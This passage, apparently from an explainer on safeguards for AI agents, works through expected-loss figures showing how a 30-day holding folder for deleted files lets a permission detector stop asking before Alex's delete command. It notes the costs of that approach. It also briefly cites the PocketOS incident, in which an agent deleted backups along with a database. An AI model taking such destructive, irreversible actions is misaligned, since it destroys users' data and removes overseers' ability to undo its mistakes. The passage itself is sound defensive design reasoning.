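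To keep the action reversible, the agent could move the ten files to a holding folder that empties after 30 days. The detector would have no more information than before, but its mistakes would do less harm. Under the losses assumed earlier, allowing Alex's command leads to an average loss of 20, while asking someone leads to a loss of 1. If having to retrieve a file from the folder is a loss of only 3, the average loss from allowing the command falls to 0.6. That is less than the loss from asking, so the detector no longer needs to ask.

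Keeping deleted files in a folder for a while takes storage and extra engineering. It also slows cleanup, which matters if Alex was deleting the files because the disk was full. The agent must also be unable to empty the folder, since the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the backups along with the database. Some actions, such as sending a message or publishing a secret, can't be undone. Even with files, someone has to notice the mistake before the folder empties. If Alex's colleague is away for six weeks, her file will be gone before she looks for it.
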